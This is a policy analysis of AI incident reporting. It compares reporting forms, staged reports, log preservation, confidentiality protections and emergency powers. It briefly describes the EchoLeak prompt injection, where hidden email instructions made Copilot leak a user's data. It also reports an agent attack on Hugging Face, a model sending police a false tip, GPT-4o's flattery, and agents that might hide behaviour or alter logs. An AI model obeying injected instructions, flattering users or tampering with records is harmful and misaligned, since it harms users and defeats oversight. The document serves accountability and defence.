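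The OECD tried to find a middle way in its common reporting framework of March 2025. Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own incident monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. They kept 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 that filled gaps. Of the resulting 29, only seven are mandatory:

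- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system was related to the incident;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- the severity;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the name of its developer are optional. This is reasonable for a form that anyone may use, since a rejected rental applicant may not know which software the landlord used. The same rule would be far too lenient for a developer, which could complete the mandatory part without saying which of its models was involved. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting national authorities make more of the criteria mandatory.

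The OECD's decision to make severity a mandatory field is harder to defend. Reporters choose from a scale that runs from "hazard" through "serious incident" to "disaster", and a developer and a victim will often choose differently. Yet the OECD leaves optional some facts that a company could look up quickly.

### Where the forms differ

The European Union has drawn up forms for companies that must report incidents by law. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft form for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission published a second form, for the most powerful general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

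Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with those of the OECD and CSET. They found the most agreement on the main types of harm, and large differences elsewhere:

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end and detection | First known occurrence | Start and end |
| AI system | Product identifiers, such as a serial number and software version | How people were using it, its autonomy and its interaction with other AI systems | System card, model card and datasheet |
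| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause later | Categories such as human error or overreliance, with room to explain | Technical and other factors |
| People affected | Mainly users | Groups such as children, workers and businesses | Users and non-users |

Sidhu and colleagues attribute much of this to disagreement about what reports are for. If a report only has to alert officials to an incident worth investigating, a product number and a short description may be enough. If researchers have to find the cause from the report alone, they need much more information. If the agency wants to find patterns, such as whether models without a certain safeguard cause more harm, it needs the same few facts about every incident.

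Some of the differences would affect which harms officials can see. The shoppers in CSET's example are not users of the facial recognition system, so a form that concentrates on users could record nobody as affected. Even a simple field like an incident's "end date" can confuse people, because it might mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Those days could be months apart if the system had wrongly put someone on a blacklist.

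Forms also have to balance tick boxes against free text. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. Someone using broad categories could record both as a collision with physical injury and miss the difference that an engineer needs. Without any free text, an agency would also struggle to recognise a kind of failure that the form's designers had not anticipated. However, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, recommend avoiding narrative text in standard reports because it can reveal private information. An agency could ask for both and withhold the narrative when it publishes the data.

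### A short notice first, the causes later

Many of these disputes are easier to settle if a report doesn't have to be complete at once. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggested staged reporting, which lets a company wait until a final report to explain the causes.

An initial report may have to leave the causes of an incident for later. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the reason was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had made several changes that each looked beneficial. OpenAI later suggested that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. On the first day, it could have reported what the model was doing and which version was affected, but it could only have guessed at the root cause.

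The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets out the stages. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes them:

1. The developer files an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.
2. While the incident remains unresolved, it files an update every four weeks.
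3. It files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.
4. It keeps its records for five years.

The initial report covers seven of the code's nine items, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The developer can wait to report any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses. If it doesn't yet know something the initial report requires, it has to record that the information is missing. The more severe the incident, the more detail it must give.

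The deadline for the final report is counted from the day the incident is resolved, so a developer could delay explaining the incident by keeping the case open. The four-weekly updates limit this if agency staff read them and ask why the case is still open.

The Commission's draft for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), lets a company file its initial and final reports together when it already knows the cause. It also has separate entries for the dates when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. An agency can use the first two dates to work out how long the incident went unnoticed. A long gap between the second and third suggests that the company's staff didn't understand the rules, or hoped they didn't apply.

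Sidhu and colleagues propose their own form for staged reports. The agency gives each incident a number, which links the first notice to all later reports. Reporters mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, so they don't have to invent a figure or leave a blank. The form defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal. However, it requires the model's name and version and has no "unknown" box for either, so many members of the public would have to guess the version or give up.

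### What the older forms miss about AI agents

Dixon and Frase's list and the OECD's framework both date from early 2025, before AI agents were involved in many of the incidents that now worry governments. They work best when a system receives one input and produces one harmful output, such as a false match. An agent may take hundreds of steps, use several tools and pass part of the task to other agents before anything goes wrong. The OECD's framework has optional fields for an AI system's autonomy and for interactions between several AI systems. Neither the list nor the framework has a field for the tools an agent used, the permissions it had or who gave it the task.

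EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, shows what this leaves out. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal the recipient's private information without the recipient doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts don't establish whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Developers would fix these problems differently, and only the logs could show which one occurred.

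Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports on agents describe the tools an agent had, what each tool let it do and what access it required, along with the relevant parts of the log, edited to remove private data. The developer would keep the rest for investigators:

- complete logs of what went into and came out of the model and the software around it;
- a record of what changed in each new version;
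- the state of each tool before, during and after the incident, such as the contents of a shopping cart;
- how the agent got access to each tool, for example with a password from the user or an account it created itself.

Logs often include the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat. Investigators can't treat this reasoning as proof of why the model acted, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

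Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list 17 items to record about an agent when someone attacks it. Several items compare what the agent could do with what it did. For example, an operator may have designed a coding agent to work alone, but if a person approved the change that exposed private data, the agent had less autonomy in practice. The agent may also have had 20 tools but used only two. The experts concentrated on attacks against agents, but Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that the same items could help describe incidents in which an agent causes the harm. They don't specify which items should be mandatory. The list works better as a checklist for investigators than as a first notice, because it includes every message the agents exchanged.

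### Whose agent was it?

The victim of an AI agent often can't name the system that harmed it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had driven the attack (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). If Hugging Face had filed a report on 16 July, it could have described the break-in in detail but might have had to leave the developer's name blank.

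To address this problem, GovAI recommends that governments require more reliable agent attribution, the ability to trace an action to a particular agent and to whoever is responsible for it. A company's name alone may not be enough. Pustozerova and colleagues would record whether the agent was acting with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity, and the full chain of people and agents that passed the task along. If a manager asks one agent to book a trip, and that agent hires a second one that steals a password, the chain shows where the trouble began.

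Attribution would also help an agency match a victim's report with the developer's, so that it doesn't count one break-in twice.

### Which data developers must keep

GovAI also wants the law to specify what data frontier developers must preserve. Companies normally delete logs to save money and protect privacy. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers choose to have no data stored.

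A 30-day limit on log retention fits badly with staged reporting. If a developer files its first report on day 15 and an update four weeks later, it could delete the original logs about two weeks before the update is due. A preservation rule should therefore bar the developer from deleting logs as soon as it discovers an incident.

That wouldn't help with an incident that nobody discovers for months. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short if an attacker gradually corrupts an agent's memory. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where an incident is more likely or would do more damage, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This seems better than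 keeping all logs for a long time, which would leave developers holding years of private conversations.

The logs must also be trustworthy, because an agent that an attacker controls, or that is hiding its behaviour, may be able to change the record of what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues want developers to keep a tamper-resistant record of an agent's full context, meaning everything the model could read at each step.

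### A minimal form

The ten fields below are the author's synthesis, and no organisation has proposed them as a set. They are meant for a company's first notice. The last column names the designs that support each field, though some of those designs would make the field optional.

| Field | Can the first answer be "unknown"? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First notice, update or final report, with the case number | No | European Commission; Sidhu and colleagues |
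| 2. Who is reporting, and their relation to the system | No | Perset and colleagues; Sidhu and colleagues |
| 3. What happened, in a few sentences | No | Perset and colleagues; CSET |
| 4. Harm or near miss, the type of harm, and who was affected | Only the number of people | CSET; Croxton and colleagues; Sidhu and colleagues |
| 5. When it began, when and how someone discovered it, and when it ended | Yes, except the discovery | European Commission; Sidhu and colleagues; IAPS |
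| 6. The AI system, its version and its developer | Yes | Ezell and colleagues; Perset and colleagues |
| 7. Suspected cause, including any deliberate misuse | Yes | Croxton and colleagues; Sidhu and colleagues |
| 8. What anyone has done about it so far | No, but "nothing" is an answer | CSET; Perset and colleagues |
| 9. For an agent: who gave it the task, whose permissions it had and which tools it used | Yes | GovAI; Ezell and colleagues; Pustozerova and colleagues |
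| 10. Whether the company has stopped deleting the relevant logs | No | GovAI; Ezell and colleagues |

The form requires an answer in every field but accepts "unknown" wherever a company might not know. This keeps most of the benefit of the FAS memo's rule, since a company could finish the form in an hour. The "unknown" answers also give the agency a list of what to ask about next, which skipped optional fields wouldn't. The tenth field, where the company confirms it is preserving data, is an addition, because the designs that call for preserving data don't suggest confirming it on the form. The company only has to tick a box, and doing so makes it harder to claim later that nobody had thought about the logs.

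The fifth field covers how the incident was discovered, since automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If outsiders discover most of a developer's incidents, the agency should ask the developer about its monitoring.

The report has no field for overall severity. Officials can rate severity from the facts, using the same scale for every company, and can ask for CSET's seven factors in the final report. The ethical assessment can also wait, and an independent body would probably do it better than the company that caused the harm. Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter form for members of the public, with fields for the AI system, the circumstances and a description of the incident.

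Nobody has tested these fields, so an agency should try them on a few developers and hospitals before writing them into law. Afterwards it should watch how people fill them in. If many companies abandon the online form partway through, it is too long. If final reports still say "unknown" under the cause, either the companies aren't investigating or they no longer have the logs. A growing share of answers under "other" means the categories are out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme based on the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That scheme would now put most incidents under "other".

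## Confidentiality and legal protection for those who report

A full incident report records when a company noticed a problem, what its engineers knew and which safeguards failed. Hoefer observes that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Suppose an engineer discovers that a developer's agent has been copying customers' passwords into an unprotected file, and that the team dismissed an alert about it a month ago. Before anyone files a report, the engineer and the company will want to know four things:

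- Who will learn who sent it?
- Who will see the trade secrets in it, and the details that could help an attacker?
- Can regulators or courts use it against the company?
- Can the company punish the engineer for sending it?

A promise of confidentiality may answer only one of these questions. A receiving agency could keep the engineer's name secret and still pass the report to a regulator, which could then fine the company. Or the law could give the company complete immunity but leave it free to fire the engineer.

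### How the aviation system protects a pilot

The FAS and ARI memos both take NASA's aviation reporting system as a model. According to *nasa asrs reports*, a page by the American pilots' association AOPA, the FAA created the programme after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing information. The programme began in April 1975. That August the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to report more if their names never reached the FAA.

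The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA handles a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form. One part of it, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Department of Justice and the FAA. If it describes an accident, they send it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and to the FAA. In both cases the names stay on.
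3. For any other report, staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. Staff delete everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the account. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA as soon as they have done this.

NASA employs retired controllers, mechanics and pilots as analysts, along with some active pilots. None of them is allowed to have a continuing job with the FAA or an airline. As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over.

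The reporter also gets two kinds of legal protection. Under the first, the FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The second applies when the FAA learns of a mistake in some other way. Suppose a controller sees a pilot stop with the aircraft's nose over the edge of a runway, and tells the FAA. The FAA can investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if:

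- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The stamped strip provides this proof. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so self-interest adds reports to the database. But a recorded violation counts against the pilot for five years even if the FAA waives the penalty, so a pilot can't rely on the waiver repeatedly.

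### Why AI companies are harder to protect

The FAA's waiver reassures an individual who fears losing a licence, but it covers only the FAA's own penalties. An AI developer is more likely to fear a lawsuit from customers or an investigation by several regulators. NIST would have no penalties to waive if it ran the hub that FAS and ARI proposed, so Congress would have to limit what other agencies and the courts could do with a report.

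Because the aviation system's protection excludes accidents, which involve death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft, it mainly covers people who report near misses and lesser mistakes. A hub that copied this rule would protect a developer who reported that its agent had almost shut down a hospital's computers. If the agent had shut them down and a patient had died, the hub would forward the report with the developer's name on it.

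Removing names would also hide less in AI than in aviation, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. If a report described a model that filed visa applications on a State Department website, anyone who had followed the news would know that it came from Anthropic. Staff could hide the developer by deleting the website, the tools and the model version, but other engineers would then learn much less from the report.

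Staged reporting also makes it harder to keep reporters' names confidential. NASA can send back the identification strip because it doesn't need further reports from the same pilot. An AI hub that expects updates and a final report has to know for months who filed the first notice. It could store names separately from reports and delete them when the case closes, but the names could leak before then.

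### Who would see what

In the FAS memo, Croxton and colleagues would let contributors reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Their other rules amount to a system of tiered access:

| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Hub staff | The whole report, including the contributor's name if given |
| Other government agencies | Sensitive details of AI systems, where relevant |
| Contributors | Redacted reports, sooner or in more detail than the public |
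| The public | Some of the data, often in less detail than the government |

A contributor that refused to share even a redacted version would lose its privileged access. In the later ARI memo, Robusto proposes that Congress write the guarantees of confidentiality and cybersecurity into law, which would make them harder for a new administration to withdraw. The law could also settle whether journalists can obtain reports through freedom of information requests.

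Tiered access is suitable when different readers need different facts about an incident. If a hidden instruction in an email can make an agent reveal private files, the agent's developer needs the exact text of the email. Other developers need to know the kind of attack and which safeguard stopped it. The public needs to know which product was affected and whether it is now safe.

However, the top tier would attract attackers because it would contain weaknesses that developers had not yet fixed. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself. Reports may also contain customers' personal data, which European privacy law protects. Leaving full logs with the developer until an investigator needs them would reduce both risks.

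Wei and Heim list competition law among the issues policymakers may need to clarify, since sharing between contributors would involve rival companies exchanging information about their products.

### When anonymity helps

Wei and Heim found that fear of being identified is a main reason individuals don't report. The fear persists even in anonymous systems, where the staff don't know who reported. It can also discourage employees from reporting internally, if they know that the law will require their company to pass on reports with names attached. A lack of confidentiality can change which kinds of incidents people report, as well as how many.

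An agency can't ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, however, and it may find the report harder to trust. Wei and Heim therefore think the case for anonymity depends on who is reporting and whether they fear retaliation. It makes most sense for people who had no part in causing the incident, such as a customer whose password the agent copied. Most systems that require companies to report are open or confidential.

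NASA's method combines some benefits of confidentiality and anonymity, since staff keep the reporter's name long enough to ask questions and then discard it. But if only three people knew about the dismissed alert, their manager could still guess who reported it.

### Protection from an employer

Because an employer can often guess who reported, Croxton and colleagues want employees who report credible threats to be legally protected from retaliation. They wrote after news reports that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it. Robusto calls the protection a "right to warn", and both memos would extend it to former employees.

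The FAS memo's model was SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred employers from blocking or punishing employees' reports of AI incidents to the appropriate government body. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later, California passed SB 53, which protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Such a law might do little for an engineer who reports copied passwords, because the harm may be too small to count as catastrophic.

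The word "credible" could also delay reports. An engineer may see an alarming log without knowing that a colleague has already fixed the fault. If the law protects only those who turn out to be right, cautious employees will wait until they are certain. Protecting anyone who reasonably believes there is a danger would lead to more false alarms, but the hub could dismiss many of them after calling the company.

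### What happens when the FTC gets a copy

The FAS memo is least clear about enforcement. Croxton and colleagues don't specify how the government would "minimize retribution" against organisations whose voluntary reports the hub passes to the FTC. This could mean that the FTC agrees not to open a case, or that it opens one but seeks a smaller fine, and a company's lawyers would view those outcomes very differently.

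The memo makes an exception for whistleblower cases, in which the organisation did not come forward, so the company's protection could depend on who reports first. The FTC should hold back if the company reports the copied passwords on Monday, but can go ahead if the engineer reports them on Sunday. This could encourage the company to report as soon as it knows that an employee is worried, but it could also encourage managers to keep bad news among a few people so that nobody else can report it.

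The promise to hide a contributor's name also makes enforcement harder. If the hub removes the company's name before sharing a report, the FTC can look for patterns but can't easily bring a case, while leaving the name in ends the contributor's anonymity outside the hub. Congress could follow the aviation system and have the hub share names only in defined cases, such as crimes and serious harm. Companies would at least know in advance which reports could reach an enforcement agency with their names attached.

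### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise to limit or rule out the use of a candid report against whoever files it. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. GovAI also wants to widen compulsory reporting, so the safe harbour would support a legal duty to report rather than replace it.

European aviation already combines mandatory reporting with legal protection. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report certain safety events within 72 hours. If the authorities learn of an unintentional breach only because someone reported it, they must generally refrain from legal proceedings, although national criminal law still applies. Employers also may not punish staff for what they reported. People lose these protections if they acted with wilful misconduct or showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk.

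Some evidence suggests that legal protection would increase reporting. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. But the physicians were predicting their own behavior, and a company with a legal department may behave differently from a doctor. A pilot could test whether legal protection leads developers to report more incidents and explain their causes better.

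Any pilot would have to settle how much legal protection to promise. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting framework. This is narrower than immunity for the incident itself. A customer could still sue over a stolen password, but the company would be no worse off for having reported the theft. For a voluntary scheme, the proposal also suggests a bond that developers would pay up front and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. The bond would give companies a reason to keep reporting, though it would have to be very large to influence a leading developer.

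The White House task force's November advice to limit regulatory liability offers much weaker protection. It does not cover private lawsuits. An investigation can also last longer than the initial 12 months, so a company that reports in the eleventh month has little assurance of protection after the twelfth.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an older American law, offers stronger protection for a narrower range of information. It shields companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of a cyberattack and restricts how regulators can use that information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the act was close to expiring. Even if Congress renews it, the act would suit a bank reporting an AI-powered attack better than a developer whose agent filed visa forms, because the developer's case involved no attacker.

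CSET's federated framework leaves much of the legal protection for reporters undecided, because each sector would adapt the rules to its own privacy and legal requirements. A hospital might be able to keep its report out of court while a bank could not, even if the same model had failed in both. Protection also depends on who receives the reports, since a professional association, which CSET lists as a possible recipient, can't promise that a regulator won't take action. In the British design for CLTR, Shaffer Shane starts with the government's own AI, so the first step doesn't need a safe harbour for companies. DSIT would need to decide what protection to offer before it asked companies to contribute to a pilot database.

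### The case against secrecy

Confidentiality can help a negligent company as much as an unlucky one. Satya Thallam, who co-wrote the FAS memo, now thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime in response to this year's testing failures. Thallam's *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) attributes those failures to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, rather than to models outsmarting the people testing them. If this is right, candid reports would often describe negligence, and a broad safe harbour would protect companies that had ignored well-known precautions.

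Secrecy can also harm the public. Customers whose passwords an AI agent has copied need to change them, but they won't know to do so if only the hub is told. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. A confidential hub could give AI companies another way to do this. Confidentiality could also hide the government's own failures. If officials received five reports of the same fault and did nothing, the public might not find out until the fault caused another incident.

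These objections are strongest when someone has been harmed. If an agent tried to copy passwords and a safeguard stopped it, no customer needs a warning, and other developers benefit from an honest account. It makes sense to keep reports of near misses more confidential than reports of incidents, as the aviation system does in practice. The public would still need regular figures on both, and the names of products that remain unsafe.

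### Protecting the report but not the facts

The usual compromise protects the report itself but leaves the underlying facts open to regulators and courts. An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how this might work. In July, one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police learned of it in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

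Suppose Anthropic had also sent a federal hub a protected report in which an engineer admitted that better monitoring would have caught the tip in July, and that an innocent person sued after detectives questioned them because of the tip. The person's lawyers couldn't get the report, but they could get the tip and its date from the police, demand Anthropic's logs and question the engineer under oath. They would still have a good chance of proving what happened.

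The compromise works here because the police knew where the tip came from. If Anthropic had told only the hub, the police would have had a false tip and no reason to suspect an AI system. A court could have ordered Anthropic to hand over its logs, but nobody would have known to ask for them. A law that protects reports should therefore also require companies to notify the people and organisations affected, and should not protect those notices.

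TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* describes SAFE, a proposed scheme for incidents caused by AI agents. A company would notify an affected organisation immediately and exposed customers within 72 hours. It would file a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. But SAFE has no safe harbour, no immunity from enforcement and no independent body to hold the reports, so a company would have little legal reason to be candid.

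The compromise is harder to apply to regulators than to private lawsuits. Suppose the hub gave the FTC Anthropic's report. If the law protected only the document, FTC lawyers could read it and then demand every log it mentioned, leaving Anthropic with almost no protection. If the law protected everything derived from the report, as the aviation rule does, a careless company could report all its failures and then argue that any later case was derived from the report. The aviation system largely avoids this problem because the FAA doesn't see who filed. Similarly, an AI hub probably shouldn't give enforcement agencies reports that identify the filer, except in cases of crime or serious harm. The agencies could still build cases from logs, victims' complaints and whistleblowers' accounts.

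### How bad rules show

If companies don't trust the protection, they may still file reports but leave out anything useful. Such a report might give the correct date and product but describe the cause only as "unexpected behaviour". The agency can check for this by comparing reports with what employees, victims and outside investigators later reveal. If a company's engineering blog explains an incident better than its report did, the company may have withheld details from the agency.

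The agency can often tell when lawyers wrote a report. Such reports tend to arrive just before the deadline, use nearly the same wording for different incidents and avoid admitting that anything failed. Lawyers can review reports, but the agency should be able to phone an engineer and get a direct answer. If every follow-up question goes through the legal department, the company probably expects the report to end up in court.

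A leak is easier to notice, because details that only the hub held will appear in the press or in an attack. Its effect on reporting may take longer to see, so staff should watch over the following months whether companies file fewer reports or more companies refuse to share redacted versions.

Other signs that the rules are too generous are a company reporting the same fault several times without fixing it, or filing protected reports only after a customer has complained or a journalist has called. The FAA's conditions suggest addressing both problems with a short deadline for qualifying for protection and less leniency for companies that have recently broken the rules.

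## What the agency does with a report

An agency that receives a report may have to decide how urgent it is, limit any ongoing harm, find the cause, get it fixed, and warn others who may have the same fault. Ortega's national security scheme for Apollo Research covers most of these steps, while the hub that FAS and ARI proposed does little beyond collecting and analysing reports. In its 2024 paper, CLTR asked DSIT to build the capacity to investigate and respond. Shaffer Shane added a proposal for emergency powers in a second report for CLTR, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, in September 2025.

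| Design | Sorting | Containment | Investigation | Corrective action | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase, CSET | Investigators take "significant" incidents | A task for the investigation agency, without details | Independent agency | Recommendations | For developers, policymakers and the public |
| Ortega, Apollo Research | The agency decides case by case | The agency coordinates it | The agency, with access to the AI system | Binding orders | Orders can cover every relevant developer |
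| Kara, GovAI | Investigators take "sufficiently serious" events | Not among the recommendations | Independent | The developer's repair plan, with follow-up | Shared across the industry |
| Shaffer Shane, CLTR | Major incidents first | Coordinated response, with emergency powers | Root causes | Directions to companies in an emergency | Shared across sectors |
| Croxton and colleagues, FAS; Robusto, ARI | Staff follow up credible threats | Staff alert other agencies | None specified | Left to other agencies | A classification of incidents, standards and guidance |

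### Sorting by urgency

None of the main designs gives staff a rule for deciding which reports to handle first, even if a report of a live attack on a hospital arrives in the same hour as a complaint about a rude chatbot. Dixon and Frase leave the definition of "significant" to a later classification, and Croxton and colleagues don't explain what makes a threat "credible".

The agency could borrow its definition of a significant incident from cybersecurity. A presidential directive that Dixon and Frase quote calls a cyber incident significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The directive applies the same test to a group of related incidents. Assessing incidents as a group would be useful for AI, because a fault in a widely used model may first appear as many trivial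 complaints, each of which would get low priority on its own.

If an agency gives all serious incidents the same label, its duty officers may not know which to handle first. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review as "nationally significant". The centre divides that class into three grades, with "national cyber emergency" at the top. An AI agency would need similar grades.

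One agency can sort reports while others respond to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive, sort and distribute reports on AI capabilities with both useful and dangerous applications. Other agencies would lead working groups with companies and civil society to reduce the risks. This would let experts on each threat handle it, but a report could sit unread if the bureau and a working group each thought the other was dealing with it.

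### Containment in the first hours

Ortega's second phase, rapid response, begins when a developer discovers an incident. Ortega illustrates it with a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid:

1. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare phishing messages to grid employees. The developer had claimed in its national security case that the model's safeguards would resist this kind of misuse, so it has to report the event.
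2. Six hours later, the developer calls the agency's emergency line. It describes the attack, what it knows about the attacker and what it has done to block the attacker's access.
3. The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack hasn't yet happened and makes sure that employees have protection against further messages. It gives the attacker's details to law enforcement.

There are strong precedents for requiring prompt notice. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately, by the fastest means available. American laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment. Nuclear plants have one to 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on severity, and must keep it informed of whether their protective measures are working. These rules carry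 over easily to software because a developer can report what it knows by phone, just as an airline can.

The precedents for containment are weaker. Besides the closure of American airspace in 2001, Ortega cites the partial evacuation around Three Mile Island, which Pennsylvania's governor, not the nuclear regulator, announced about 56 hours after the meltdown, and the evacuation of the town nearest Chernobyl after 36 hours. For biology, Ortega cites Singapore's quarantine during the 2003 SARS outbreak, while acknowledging that the outbreak did not involve laboratory research. These cases show that governments can act in an emergency, but not that an agency acts faster because it also receives incident reports.

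Software also spreads differently from radiation. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off an attacker anywhere in the world within minutes. If the attacker has downloaded the model, nobody can recall it, and the agency can only protect the likely targets. *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (Apollo Research, 2025), a summary of Ortega's scheme, gives the example of someone using AI to help make a bioweapon. The agency would then bring together specialists in AI, bioweapons and pandemics, because blocking the user's account would not destroy anything the user had already made.

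### Emergency powers over companies

In the grid example, the developer blocks the attacker before calling the agency. The agency would need legal powers if a developer refused to act or disagreed about the danger. CLTR's September 2025 report argues that the British government lacks such powers. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's note for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the report's main proposals for the UK's planned AI bill. Under these proposals, the government could demand information from AI companies in a crisis, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

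The report takes its structure from British policy on biological threats, with four aims: anticipating threats, preventing them, preparing for a crisis and responding to one. According to TIME, its 34 proposals include regular exercises for officials. An exercise could reveal, before an attack, that nobody has a developer's night-time phone number. Shaffer Shane told the magazine that without new powers, officials might find that the levers they pull are "not really attached to anything".

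Under Shaffer Shane's approach, the government accepts that companies will release more dangerous models, and release them more widely, than it would like. It prepares for the consequences instead of regulating the models. TIME presents this as a way for Britain to stay on good terms with the United States, where the Trump administration regards European-style AI regulation as hostile to American interests. The approach may keep relations good only until Britain orders an American company to restrict its model.

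British parliamentarians have since proposed similar powers. An amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by 11 MPs, would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that pose a significant risk. The government had not endorsed it when Computer Weekly reported on it. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the same aim. The government could also look at its general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, as it has invited views for a coming review of the Act (UK Government, 2026).

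A kill switch would let a British minister close data centres in Britain but not abroad. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* argues that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. The practical remedy against a foreign model might be to block British users from it, but if British hospitals and banks depended on the model, that could do more damage than the incident.

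*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes an American bill that would create powers to reduce a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend its operations or shut it down, depending on the threat. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to do these things. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is enough to matter to most developers, but the largest could afford to wait a few days while their lawyers challenged the order.

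### Who investigates

CSET's investigation agency is modeled on the NTSB. Operators must report all significant accidents in aviation, shipping, rail, road transport and pipelines to the NTSB, whose investigators visit the site, read the logs and maintenance records, and interview staff. They can't order changes. As Dixon and Frase describe, the NTSB publishes a "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements and presses states, regulators, operators and professional bodies to adopt them.

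An AI board on this model would look for the root cause of each significant incident and recommend changes. Dixon and Frase also expect the board to hold companies accountable and help deal with the consequences. These extra duties could make causes harder to find, since engineers would admit fewer mistakes to a board that assigned blame. The NTSB leaves rulemaking and penalties to other agencies.

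Kara's brief for GovAI calls for compulsory independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the EU's rules do not require such an investigation. Investigations by outsiders, such as the one by the evaluator METR, have depended on the developer's cooperation.

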